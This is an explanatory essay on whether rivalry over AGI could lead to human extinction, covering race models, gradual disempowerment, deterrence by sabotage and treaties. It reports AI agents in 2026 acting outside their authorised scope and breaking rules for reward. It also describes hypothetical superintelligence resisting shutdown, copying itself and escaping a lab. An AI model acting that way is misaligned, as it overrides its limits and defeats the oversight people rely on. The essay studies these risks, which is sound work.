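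Local conflicts usually stay local. The authors count no Cold War proxy conflict that grew into a great-power war, but they argue that the danger was high throughout. In their view, leaders contained it, sometimes only barely, because they could talk to each other, had hours to make decisions and recognised each other's nuclear red lines. The count also depends on whether China was already a great power in 1950. If it was, the Korean War became a great-power war, because Chinese and American troops fought each other for more than two years, though the fighting stayed in Korea.

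Kempkey and colleagues conclude that the null hypothesis has poor support on both great-power war and terrorism. However, they never estimate the risk of great-power war itself, so they cannot put a number on the gap. It is much easier to show that smaller wars add to a danger than to show that they account for a tenth of it, but for great-power war a tenth is believable. The First World War began with Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia, a smaller war by the paper's definition, and smaller wars would reach the threshold if only one great-power war in ten started this way.

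Few of these wars would be about AGI. Sudan's generals are fighting for control of the country, and India and Pakistan were fighting over Kashmir decades before modern AI. The paper is therefore stronger evidence that AI could make old disputes more dangerous than that people would go to war over AI.

For terrorism, the paper multiplies the number of attempts by the chance that each succeeds and the harm it does. War zones teach practical skills that people can't easily get from a manual or a chatbot, such as flying a drone while an enemy tries to stop it. Drug cartels in Mexico carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. According to later reports, people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to get drone training, but the attacks had begun to increase before those reports. What spread was also human skill rather than knowledge of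 AI. AI might also help attackers plan, or help separate groups work together, though there is little evidence for the latter.

The authors think smaller wars probably increase the expected harm from terrorism. They think attacks would likely succeed more often, but they call greater severity only "a realistic possibility" because attackers would still have to overcome physical obstacles. Severity matters most for extinction, since no number of drone attacks would kill everyone. The authors acknowledge that the effect could be much larger for biological terrorism.

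They consider the link to loss of control the most speculative and leave it for further research. An army short of time may use AI before anyone has tested it properly. A state whose institutions have broken down may replace missing officials with AI, and in the confusion of war people may be slow to notice that a system is misbehaving.

Five factors recur across these routes: the quality of leaders' information, how quickly they must decide, how threatened the great powers feel, how widely AI capabilities spread, and how far norms of restraint erode. Kempkey and colleagues recommend studying these first, because improving one could reduce several risks together. The overlap makes the total risk hard to estimate. Treating each route separately may count the spread of AI more than once, but it also misses how one route could make another worse. All the routes depend on weaker states and armed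 groups obtaining highly capable AI, and Kempkey and colleagues do not try to predict when that will happen.

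## Could a struggle between people end with AI systems in control?

Kempkey and colleagues leave loss of control for later research, but other writers have described how rivalry between people could end with AI systems in charge. Rivals racing to finish first might build an AI that none of them can control. Or each might hand more and more decisions to AI to keep up with the others, until people could no longer regain control of those decisions. Either outcome would satisfy the fourth premise, because no human party could then stop what was happening.

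### Why racing teams skimp on safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman use a simple mathematical model to work out how cautious competing developers would be. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each starts with a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

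The result depends on three other quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *e* is their enmity. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0, it doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- *µ* is the importance of capability. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*. When *µ* is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the whole gap between the weakest possible team and the strongest. When *µ* is 10, it gains only a tenth of that gap.

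Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the truth in 2013, since researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win, so on average it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes its AI more likely to cause a disaster, so on average it loses *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens at a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If this is above 1, they take every precaution.

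With two teams, full enmity and *µ* = 1, safety falls to 0.5, so there is an even chance of disaster. Each team then has a 25 per cent chance of building an AI that works. If both had taken every precaution, each would have had a 50 per cent chance, but either could have gained by skipping some precautions while the other did not.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 1:

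| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |

More teams usually mean more danger. A team with many rivals would probably lose, so it has less to lose by cutting corners. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

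Knowing more about teams' capabilities also makes the race more dangerous, which was an unexpected result. A team that knows it is weak will take risks, because caution would mean almost certain defeat. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, so at full enmity (*e* = 1) a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3. Kreps hoped that governments would be safer if they could follow one another's progress. That might help them avoid a war, but on this model it could also lead them to take more risks with their own AI.

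The high figures in the table depend on high enmity. A government would have to hate its rival intensely to think defeat as bad as a disaster that would kill everyone. A more ordinary enmity of 0.1 removes much, but not all, of the danger. In the model, teams also know exactly how much risk they are taking, and any team can be completely safe if it is willing to go slowly enough. Real developers may think a system is safe when it is not, and then even friendly rivals could cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues give good reasons to expect competition to reduce caution, but their percentages are not forecasts.

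### Losing control in a race

Rendall and colleagues argue that loss of control is the new danger in an AI arms race. States in earlier races risked falling behind or provoking a war. In an AI race, they also risk building a misaligned superintelligence that might try to stop people from dismantling it, which a nuclear warhead cannot do.

In their view, a race would leave less time to work out how to align AI and would divert money and staff from that research. Secrecy would make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety and for the public to discuss the danger. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

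The number of projects matters even if most developers are careful, because the least cautious one could decide the outcome. Suppose ten developers each examine a dangerous system, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead with it is 65 per cent. Leaders might also accept a danger they understood. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they found falling behind unacceptable, in the spirit of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

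Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion from the same danger and wanted the United States to race to gain a comfortable lead, part of which it could use for safety work. Armstrong's model supports him in one respect, since a leader with a bigger lead can be more cautious. But racing for that lead has its own risks, and the winner might not use it for safety. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned.

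Governments can also use the race as a reason to weaken rules. Abiri (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" in the law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. In May 2025, for example, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that without it America would lose to China. The ban did not become law. Abiri argues that such sacrifices gain very little, because the performance gap between American and Chinese AI shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months.

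Abiri also questions whether good rules slow developers down much. Companies report that clear rules help them plan, and research on environmental regulation has generally found only small effects on competitiveness. If the same is true of AI, the race is less dangerous than it looks. In Armstrong's model, halving the amount that precautions slow a team down (which raises *µ* from 1 to 2) lowers the risks in the first row of the table from 50, 67 and 67 per cent to 0, 33 and 42 per cent. However, keeping a superintelligence under control may take far more time than meeting a pollution standard.

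### What developers did in 2026

In 2026, AI agents at leading developers acted outside their authorised scope on several occasions. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on such incidents as evidence that AI already knowingly breaks rules in pursuit of reward. These incidents weaken the assumption that an owner's AI will do what its owner wants, even at today's level of capability. They are much weaker evidence that AI will seize power, because an agent can break a rule to score well on a task without seeking power, and the developers were able to intervene. The incidents also don't prove that competition was to blame, since a developer with no rivals might have made the same mistakes.

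Despite competing with each other, AI developers seem to have shown some restraint. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training and a longer delay to its largest planned training run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a model due for release in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. According to the news agency ANI, both companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them.

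These pauses suggest that the developers care about more than winning, since they stopped work while others continued. But most of the pauses were short and followed embarrassing failures, so they are weak evidence of what the companies would do if caution meant losing the race. In February, according to Semafor, Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The leader in Armstrong's model behaves similarly, becoming more cautious as its lead grows.

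### Handing decisions to AI

People could also lose control without any accident or rebellion. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and economies serve people tolerably well largely because they depend on people. About 60 per cent of American national income goes to workers, who spend much of it on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs security services staffed by people who can refuse orders, as soldiers in Moscow did in 1991.

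AI that could do all this work would remove the need for people, and competition would encourage everyone to use it. A company that waited for a human manager to approve each decision would lose business to one that let AI decide immediately. A country that relied on human soldiers and planners would fear falling behind one that did not. Kulveit and colleagues expect that those who resist this pressure will eventually be displaced by those who give in.

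The change could be hard to notice. Suppose firms run by AI start with 1 per cent of an economy and grow by 20 per cent a year, while firms run by people grow by 3 per cent. After about 30 years, the AI-run firms make up more than half of the economy. The human-run firms have also more than doubled in size, so their owners may feel they are doing well.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win business while producing work that fits human values less well, people could start to lose control while they still hold the jobs.

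Armies face particularly strong pressure to hand control to AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will conclude that AI should replace human operators because it is faster and possibly cheaper. Military operations could then become too complex for anyone to supervise properly. The paper suggests that each country might sensibly insist that its enemies keep people in charge of their weapons. A country would normally welcome an enemy fleet that was slow to react, but it would have good reason to worry if nobody on the other side could call that fleet off.

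People would still have the legal right to switch the AI off, but this might not help them much. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may be able to stop a system in principle and still be unable to manage without it. If a hospital lets AI run its pharmacy for twenty years, it may no longer employ anyone who can do the job. The paper adds that organisations can avoid this by keeping backup systems and trained staff and practising the change-over. But those precautions cost money, so competition discourages them too.

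One institution may also fail to protect people from another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to citizens who have lost their jobs. The citizens can still buy food, but they rely on the government for their income, and it no longer relies on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which have less reason to take notice of their citizens.

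Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. People might remain comfortable but lose their influence, or they might become unable to meet their basic needs. In the worse case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and markets stop producing what people need to live. They say this could "plausibly" lead to extinction. They make a good case that people could lose influence, but the claim about extinction has much less support. Some people would own shares in the AI companies, and others might live by farming land that nobody else wanted. Extinction would require every such group to die out.

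The account also leaves out much of what people might do to stop the process. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that such scenarios treat society as passive and include many effects that make the danger worse but hardly any that would reduce it. Workers have often organised against new technology. In 2023, for example, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. The workers AI threatens today are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier groups did. Jedlička also expects countries to follow different paths, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

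This is a strong objection to the idea that disempowerment would be smooth and the same everywhere, but a weaker reason to expect safety. Protesters can win rules within one country, but that country may then fear losing ground to a rival that has no such rules. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that AI could help governments predict and suppress unrest. Jedlička himself thinks the result could be a major social conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people whom it has harmed. Disempowerment would then not be gradual, and the danger would be closer to the revolts de Garis and Torres describe.

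### Would AI leave people alone?

AI systems that gained control might not want to hurt anyone. Agents with conflicting goals often cooperate, avoid each other or ignore each other. Cleaner fish, for example, swim safely into the mouths of larger fish to eat their parasites, and most people never think about deep-sea creatures. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) cites an opposing argument from Matthew Barnett that an AI which no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them.

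These examples give good reason to doubt that conflicting goals must lead to a fight to the death. But an AI could destroy people without fighting them, by taking what they need to live. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking's example of an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods their anthill to build a hydroelectric dam. Unlike the cleaner fish, which larger fish spare because they are useful, the ants have nothing to offer the engineer and no way to punish the engineer for flooding them.

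Mohseni uses bargaining theory to show why this matters. In his model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and AI makes each unit more productive. If resources become ten times as productive, people need only a tenth of them to live as well as they did before AI. An AI that does not care about people would still give them that tenth if it could produce more with their help and 90 per cent of the resources than it could alone with all of them. If the AI could produce 95 per cent as much without their help, it would do better to keep everything.

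Even an AI that needed no help might give people resources to keep the peace. In the same example, it would offer them a tenth of the resources only if they could otherwise destroy more than a tenth of what it could produce. Peaceful coexistence between selfish parties therefore depends on a balance of power. Mohseni argues that the balance would tip as AI became more capable, unless the AI cared about people for their own sake.

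He assumes this loss of human leverage and gives reasons for it, but his model doesn't prove it. New jobs that only people can do might keep appearing, in which case AI would still need people. His standard is also much higher than survival, since people who got a twentieth of the resources would be worse off than before AI but not extinct.

Competition between owners could weaken people's position further. Mohseni finds that if AI systems that keep more for themselves also spread faster, AI will stay aligned only as long as people reliably punish systems that misbehave, for instance by retiring them. A government would find it hard to retire its best AI during a struggle with a rival it feared.

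### Rivalry or misalignment?

An AI that escapes control because its makers were in a hurry is a misaligned AI, so this part of the power-struggle argument may just be the better-known argument about misalignment. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes that argument without relying on rivalry. It expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, so a single developer with no competitors would be enough to cause it.

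Comparing rival developers with a lone developer shows how much of the danger comes from competition. In Armstrong's model, a lone team takes every precaution, so competition accounts for all the danger. In MIRI's view, no one can yet make the technology completely safe, and competition mainly brings the disaster forward and leaves less time to prevent it. The truth could lie in between. If a lone developer would have a 20 per cent chance of losing control and racing developers a 50 per cent chance, the struggle adds 30 percentage points. Counting the whole 50 per cent as a risk from power struggles, and then adding a separate risk from misalignment, would count the first 20 per cent twice.

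Delegation of control to AI fits the power-struggle argument better. Kulveit and colleagues stress that human influence could gradually disappear even if every AI system followed its instructions and none tried to seize power. Rivalry is the main cause, because each company or state gives up control because it fears rivals that already have. Mohseni notes that even if AI remains a tool, ordinary people would be bargaining with whoever controls it, so they could lose their leverage over a few owners in the same way.

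The two routes also need different levels of AI. Rendall and colleagues expect people to lose control mainly to superintelligence, whereas delegation could begin with AI that is only as good as the experts it replaces. But delegation is slow and need not involve fighting, and its most likely result is that people survive but have little say. The argument for extinction is stronger if a struggle leads to misaligned superintelligence, but then the AI's goals would explain the extinction, rather than the hostility between its makers.

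## Would the rivals see the danger and hold back?

A struggle over AGI that might kill everyone threatens the winner as much as the loser, so rivals who understood this would have good reason to stay out of it. This is a serious objection to the third premise, that rivals fight over AGI and cannot settle the matter by agreement. The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the threat of an all-powerful, malevolent computer is "don't build one". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reply in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that this advice is harder to follow than it sounds, because people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and cooperate to prevent anyone from building it.

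### How the payoffs change

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give four versions of the game, the first of which is the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind. Each number below is what one of the two states gets, and, as before, only the ranking of the numbers matters.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | It alone holds back | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
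| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Governments still face the dilemma when they take the dangers into account. Doubts about domination make winning less attractive, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is then no longer the dominant choice. But a government that races is still as well off as one that holds back if its rival holds back, and better off if its rival races, so a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would race.

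If the two states can make AI safer and war less likely by working together, each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A state that expects its rival to hold back gets a payoff of 5 by doing the same and only 3 by racing. If it expects the rival to race, it should still race. Game theorists call this a *trust dilemma*. Two farmers on the same river might face one if both must raise their stretch of the bank to keep either farm from flooding. A farmer who doubts his neighbour will spend his money on sandbags instead, because raising only his own bank would let the water in through the neighbour's field.

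In the model, the dangers lower the payoff for racing together but not for racing alone. Yet a state racing alone could also lose control of its AI or provoke an attack. If these dangers cut its payoff from 4 to 2, the problem becomes a trust dilemma even without extra benefit from cooperation.

The race could also become a game of chicken. Suppose racing together has a payoff of −1, which is worse than losing, but racing alone is still worth 4. Each state would then hold back if it were sure its rival would race, and race if it were sure its rival would hold back. Each would therefore have a reason to commit itself visibly to racing, but if both did, they would end up racing together, the worst outcome for each.

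In a trust dilemma, how much a state must trust its rival before holding back depends on what it would lose if that trust were misplaced. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. With the numbers in the last row of the table, holding back is worth 5*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better if *p* is more than one third. If being left behind were a calamity worth −10 instead of 0, *p* would have to be more than about 85 per cent. This calculation puts more weight on the numbers than the paper does, but it shows why two governments could agree that restraint was best and still both race.

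### When the reasons for racing are reasons not to

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the beliefs that make people want a race to superintelligence should also make them fear one. People who want the United States to race believe that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that other states know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both beliefs for the sake of argument and identify three dangers that follow from them.

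One danger is war, since a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack before the project was finished. The racing state could avoid this if its rival had not noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then it would have no one to race against. It could try to hide the project, but such large data centres would be very difficult to hide. The rival might also not attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety. Spying creates a similar problem, because the leader gains little by racing if the rival can steal the AI, and the rival has more reason to attack if it can't.

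Another danger is losing control of the AI. An AI that could overwhelm every army would be just as dangerous to its makers if it escaped. Such an advantage would probably have to come suddenly, because a gradual one would give other states time to catch up or interfere. But a sudden leap would leave engineers little time to check whether their methods of control still worked.

The last danger is domestic, because the few people in charge of a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. If the United States raced to build one to protect its democracy from China, the people running the project might end that democracy themselves.

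Katzke and Futerman therefore give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

This is a strong reply to someone who expects superintelligence to bring total military dominance, but it is weaker for expert-level AGI. The paper partly acknowledges this, noting that a state might benefit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, in which case getting it first would matter less. A race for a moderate advantage would be less likely to start a war, and therefore less obviously foolish.

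The argument also assumes that leaders who believe in the power of superintelligence will believe in its dangers. A leader could easily accept that it wins wars but dismiss the idea that anyone might lose control of it. Even a leader who took both seriously might still build it. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control and ending human life. If it doesn't go ahead, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. It therefore accepts the 10 per cent risk. The physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the first atomic bomb, took the opposite view, saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

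The American leaders in this example are rational and well informed, and they knowingly risk everyone's death. But even with the same values, they would hold back if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20 per cent to 5.

### Recognising the danger in time

Swoboda and colleagues examine the claim that people would have many chances to prevent a superintelligence from killing them. People could decline to build it, keep control of its electricity and chips, refuse to automate the whole economy, keep it away from weapons of mass destruction, or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that these measures would work once it exists, because it could hack into the systems it needed, persuade people to help it, and store copies of itself elsewhere.

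It seems more promising for the rivals to stop before reaching artificial general intelligence, but that isn't easy either. New AI models have had abilities that their developers failed to predict, and developers still understand little of how the models work. Experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the risk that one side must be badly wrong. Companies also have a commercial reason to believe the side that sees less risk. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading developer joined. The pauses of 2026 show that developers will sometimes stop, though mostly after something has gone wrong.

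If AI obeys its owners, later chances to hold back are more useful, because a government can keep its AI away from nuclear weapons without having to outwit it. But each government would have to make that decision separately, and none could easily be sure that its rivals had done the same.

Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. This suggests that real rivals might not hold back, but the evidence is weak because players in a game don't risk their own cities.

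### Threatening sabotage

Rivals might also hold back if each could wreck the other's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a deterrence system called "mutual assured AI malfunction". A government that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would secretly sabotage the project. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Every government would expect this, so none would try to build superintelligence.

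Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such threats might slow AI down for a while, but they doubt the arrangement would be stable. Few cyberattacks have done severe damage, even in wars between states with strong cyber forces. A well-funded project could also guard its buildings and use AI to find and repair flaws in its software. Once spies and hackers could no longer get in, rivals could attack it only with missiles. But according to RAND's analysts, neither the United States nor China could hit all of the other's AI-related targets without nuclear weapons.

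The missiles might also hit the wrong building. Suppose a country has 1,000 data centres, and ten are secretly training a forbidden system. Its rival's intelligence service correctly identifies nine of the ten, but also wrongly suspects 5 per cent of the other 990, or about 50. Only about 15 per cent of the suspected data centres would be training the system.

Deterrence also requires both governments to believe the threat of sabotage. A government that regarded superintelligence as an ordinary product might not expect anyone to bomb a data centre over it. Sabotage would also do little to stop improvements in chips and training methods, which could eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. Each side would still want AI designed to defeat the other, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear this could encourage AI to seek power. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also criticise the strategy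 in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

The policy uses the threat of a preventive attack to avoid a race. If a government ignored the threat, its rival would have to back down or risk starting a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they can't determine whether an AGI race or deterrence brings a greater risk of nuclear escalation. They think deterrence is mainly useful for buying time for cooperation, though too much hostility could make cooperation impossible.

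### Promising not to use a lead

A state in the lead could instead try to persuade its rivals that they have nothing to fear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. This is the commitment problem that Fearon described, and AI makes it worse in two ways. A penalty that would hurt the United States today might matter little once AI had made the country far richer and stronger. American intentions might also change, because voters replaced the country's leaders or because those leaders were tempted by the chance to dominate the world.

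Expensive gestures would do little to reassure rivals. If the United States spent a fortune now to show its good intentions, rivals still could not tell whether it was sincere, because a government that secretly planned to dominate everyone would be willing to spend as much. Such a government would have even more to gain from avoiding an attack while it built its AI.

A penalty for breaking the promise could work better. If domination is worth 100 to an aggressive government, a penalty of at least 100 gives it no reason to break its word. A peaceful government would never incur the penalty. In Patell and Guest's model, both kinds of government make the promise and keep it, so rivals never learn which kind they are dealing with but no longer need to know.

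A large enough penalty is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if they benefited. Other countries might be unable to punish a state that dominated them. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. The United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would then have to attack the host and its intended victim at the same time.

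The United States could also try to make itself unable to attack. It could build weapons that fire only in response to aggression, but both sides would have a reason to try to trick the sensors. It could train AI to refuse to help attack another country, but developers can't yet make AI refuse such requests reliably, and it would still have to prove that it had no other AI hidden. According to the paper, the United States is very unlikely to accept the more drastic of these limits today.

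Their more modest proposals include appointing officials with a record of restraint, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI should behave, and giving Congress more say over a first strike. The last could be difficult, since the Trump administration maintained that it did not need Congress's approval for its 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme. Public limits on AI weapons could even alarm rivals, who might infer that America was close to having them.

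In the hardest case, an adversary is sure that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage and wants to use it against them. Patell and Guest think their measures would probably not completely reassure such an adversary. Promises could reassure an unsure adversary much more. Suppose it sees a 60 per cent chance that AI can give anyone such an advantage, a 60 per cent chance that America would then be the one to get it, and a 50 per cent chance that America would abuse it. The overall danger is 18 per cent, and if American restraint halves the last figure, it falls to 9 per cent. In the earlier example of states A and B, B would choose peace if the danger was below about 12 per cent, even if war did it no harm. The promise also only has to last until the adversary catches up or finds another way to protect itself.

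### Agreeing not to build it

The most direct way to avoid a struggle over AGI would be to agree that nobody should build it. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that a race can end in only four ways:

- an agreement or an outside force stops it;
- one party builds strong AGI and stops the others;
- the racers destroy one another's ability to continue;
- several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time.

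Aguirre expects attempts to win outright to lead to war, because nuclear-armed rivals would not wait for someone to carry out a pivotal act against them. If several parties reached superintelligence at about the same time, either AI would take control or hostile powers would each have enormous force. He concludes that people should stop the race.

This list leaves out some less dramatic endings. Progress might become too expensive to continue, or several states might own AGI and deter one another, as nuclear states do. Aguirre accepts that expert-level AI might be manageable, since the world already manages many clever people. But he expects competition to push developers beyond that level, so his case against AGI depends heavily on the more capable AI that would follow.

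He proposes that governments cap the computing power that anyone could use to train or run an AI. Only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, so governments could check compliance through those companies, and security features built into the chips would help enforce the caps. Developers of AI that was highly autonomous, general and intelligent would also face strict liability for any harm it did. Companies could still build more limited AI for medicine, science and other work.

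Aguirre expects every country to object that its rivals would "rush ahead". He answers that rivals can stop once they see that they are in a "suicide race" that nobody can win. He gives the example of the United States and the Soviet Union, which realised near the end of the Cold War that a nuclear attack would be disastrous for the attacker even if nobody fired back, and then agreed to reduce their arsenals. This shows that bitter enemies can change course, but by then the two countries had competed for about forty years and built tens of thousands of warheads. It may also be harder to agree that an AI race is suicidal, because each government can hope that its own engineers will keep control.

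Even governments that agreed about the danger would need a way to catch cheating. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspection conflicts with security. Inspectors must see enough to be sure a state is keeping the agreement, but not so much that they learn its military secrets. This is easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian equipment and the rest of the economy doesn't use it.

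A superintelligence project might meet both conditions, since it would probably need huge data centres that satellites could see. Katzke and Futerman think a treaty on AI in general would probably fail, because military and civilian systems are almost impossible to tell apart. Expert-level AGI would raise a similar problem, since a company might use it to write software and design drugs, and an army could use the same system to plan a cyberattack. A ban on AGI would therefore be harder to check than a ban on superintelligence. Even a ban on superintelligence would become difficult to check if developers learned to spread training over many small sites or use far fewer chips.

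But inspections don't have to be perfect. Suppose a government thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that its rival is honest. If an inspection that would catch 60 per cent of cheats finds nothing, the government raises its estimate to 38 per cent. That is enough for it to hold back if it needs only the one-third chance from the earlier calculation. If being left behind would be disastrous and it needs 85 per cent, the inspection would have to catch about 82 per cent of cheats, even if the government's initial estimate were 50 per cent.

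Katzke and Futerman expect a treaty on superintelligence to need little enforcement, because a state that understood the danger would gain nothing by cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the penalties would have to be very strong, and mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point. Their caution seems wiser, because one government that did not share the others' fears could break the agreement.

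### If the other side races anyway

People who favour racing can accept most of these arguments and still doubt that a rival will stop. Holding back alone is the worst outcome in all four versions of the payoffs. A state that did so would give up its lead and still face most of the dangers of AI, because a rival's uncontrolled superintelligence would not stay within the rival's borders.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no state can be certain its rival will race no matter what, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race too. They don't say what a state should do if it were certain. In 2025 they did not think a race between states had begun, since governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many companies were giving their models away. They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no public evidence that China was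 racing to AGI. That same year, Aguirre thought a race was under way between companies and "somewhat between countries". If the sceptics were right, an American programme meant to beat China could have caused China to start racing.

Supporters of racing also argue that AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, and that each year of delay postpones these benefits. They add that safety researchers need advanced AI to study and to help with their work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Safety tests are also of little use if competition prevents a developer from stopping when the results are bad. This is a good answer to the claim that racing helps safety, but delay could still deprive people who are ill now of cures.

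### What governments and companies had done by October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him, according to ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whatever its rivals did. The other two steps require companies and countries to trust one another, and they remained proposals.

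President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News and the Associated Press. On 29 September he signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It might make accidents less likely, but it gives China no assurance about what the American government would do with superintelligence.

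The two governments have also begun to talk. Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that Washington announced the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents on 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. In its statement, China called the dialogue simply the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune.

If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese network, China might mistake it for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation through the incident channel could prevent retaliation. But the channel does not limit AI or allow inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 but did not agree to limit their long-range nuclear missiles until 1972. If AI develops as quickly as its makers expect, a similar delay would be far too long. The next US–China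 exchange is due by November 2026.

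## How likely is it that such a struggle would kill everyone?

A struggle over AGI could escape everyone's control and kill a huge number of people without causing extinction. If a war killed 99 per cent of the world's 8.3 billion people, about 83 million would survive, roughly the population of Germany. The fifth premise therefore needs its own argument, which most writers on power struggles don't give.

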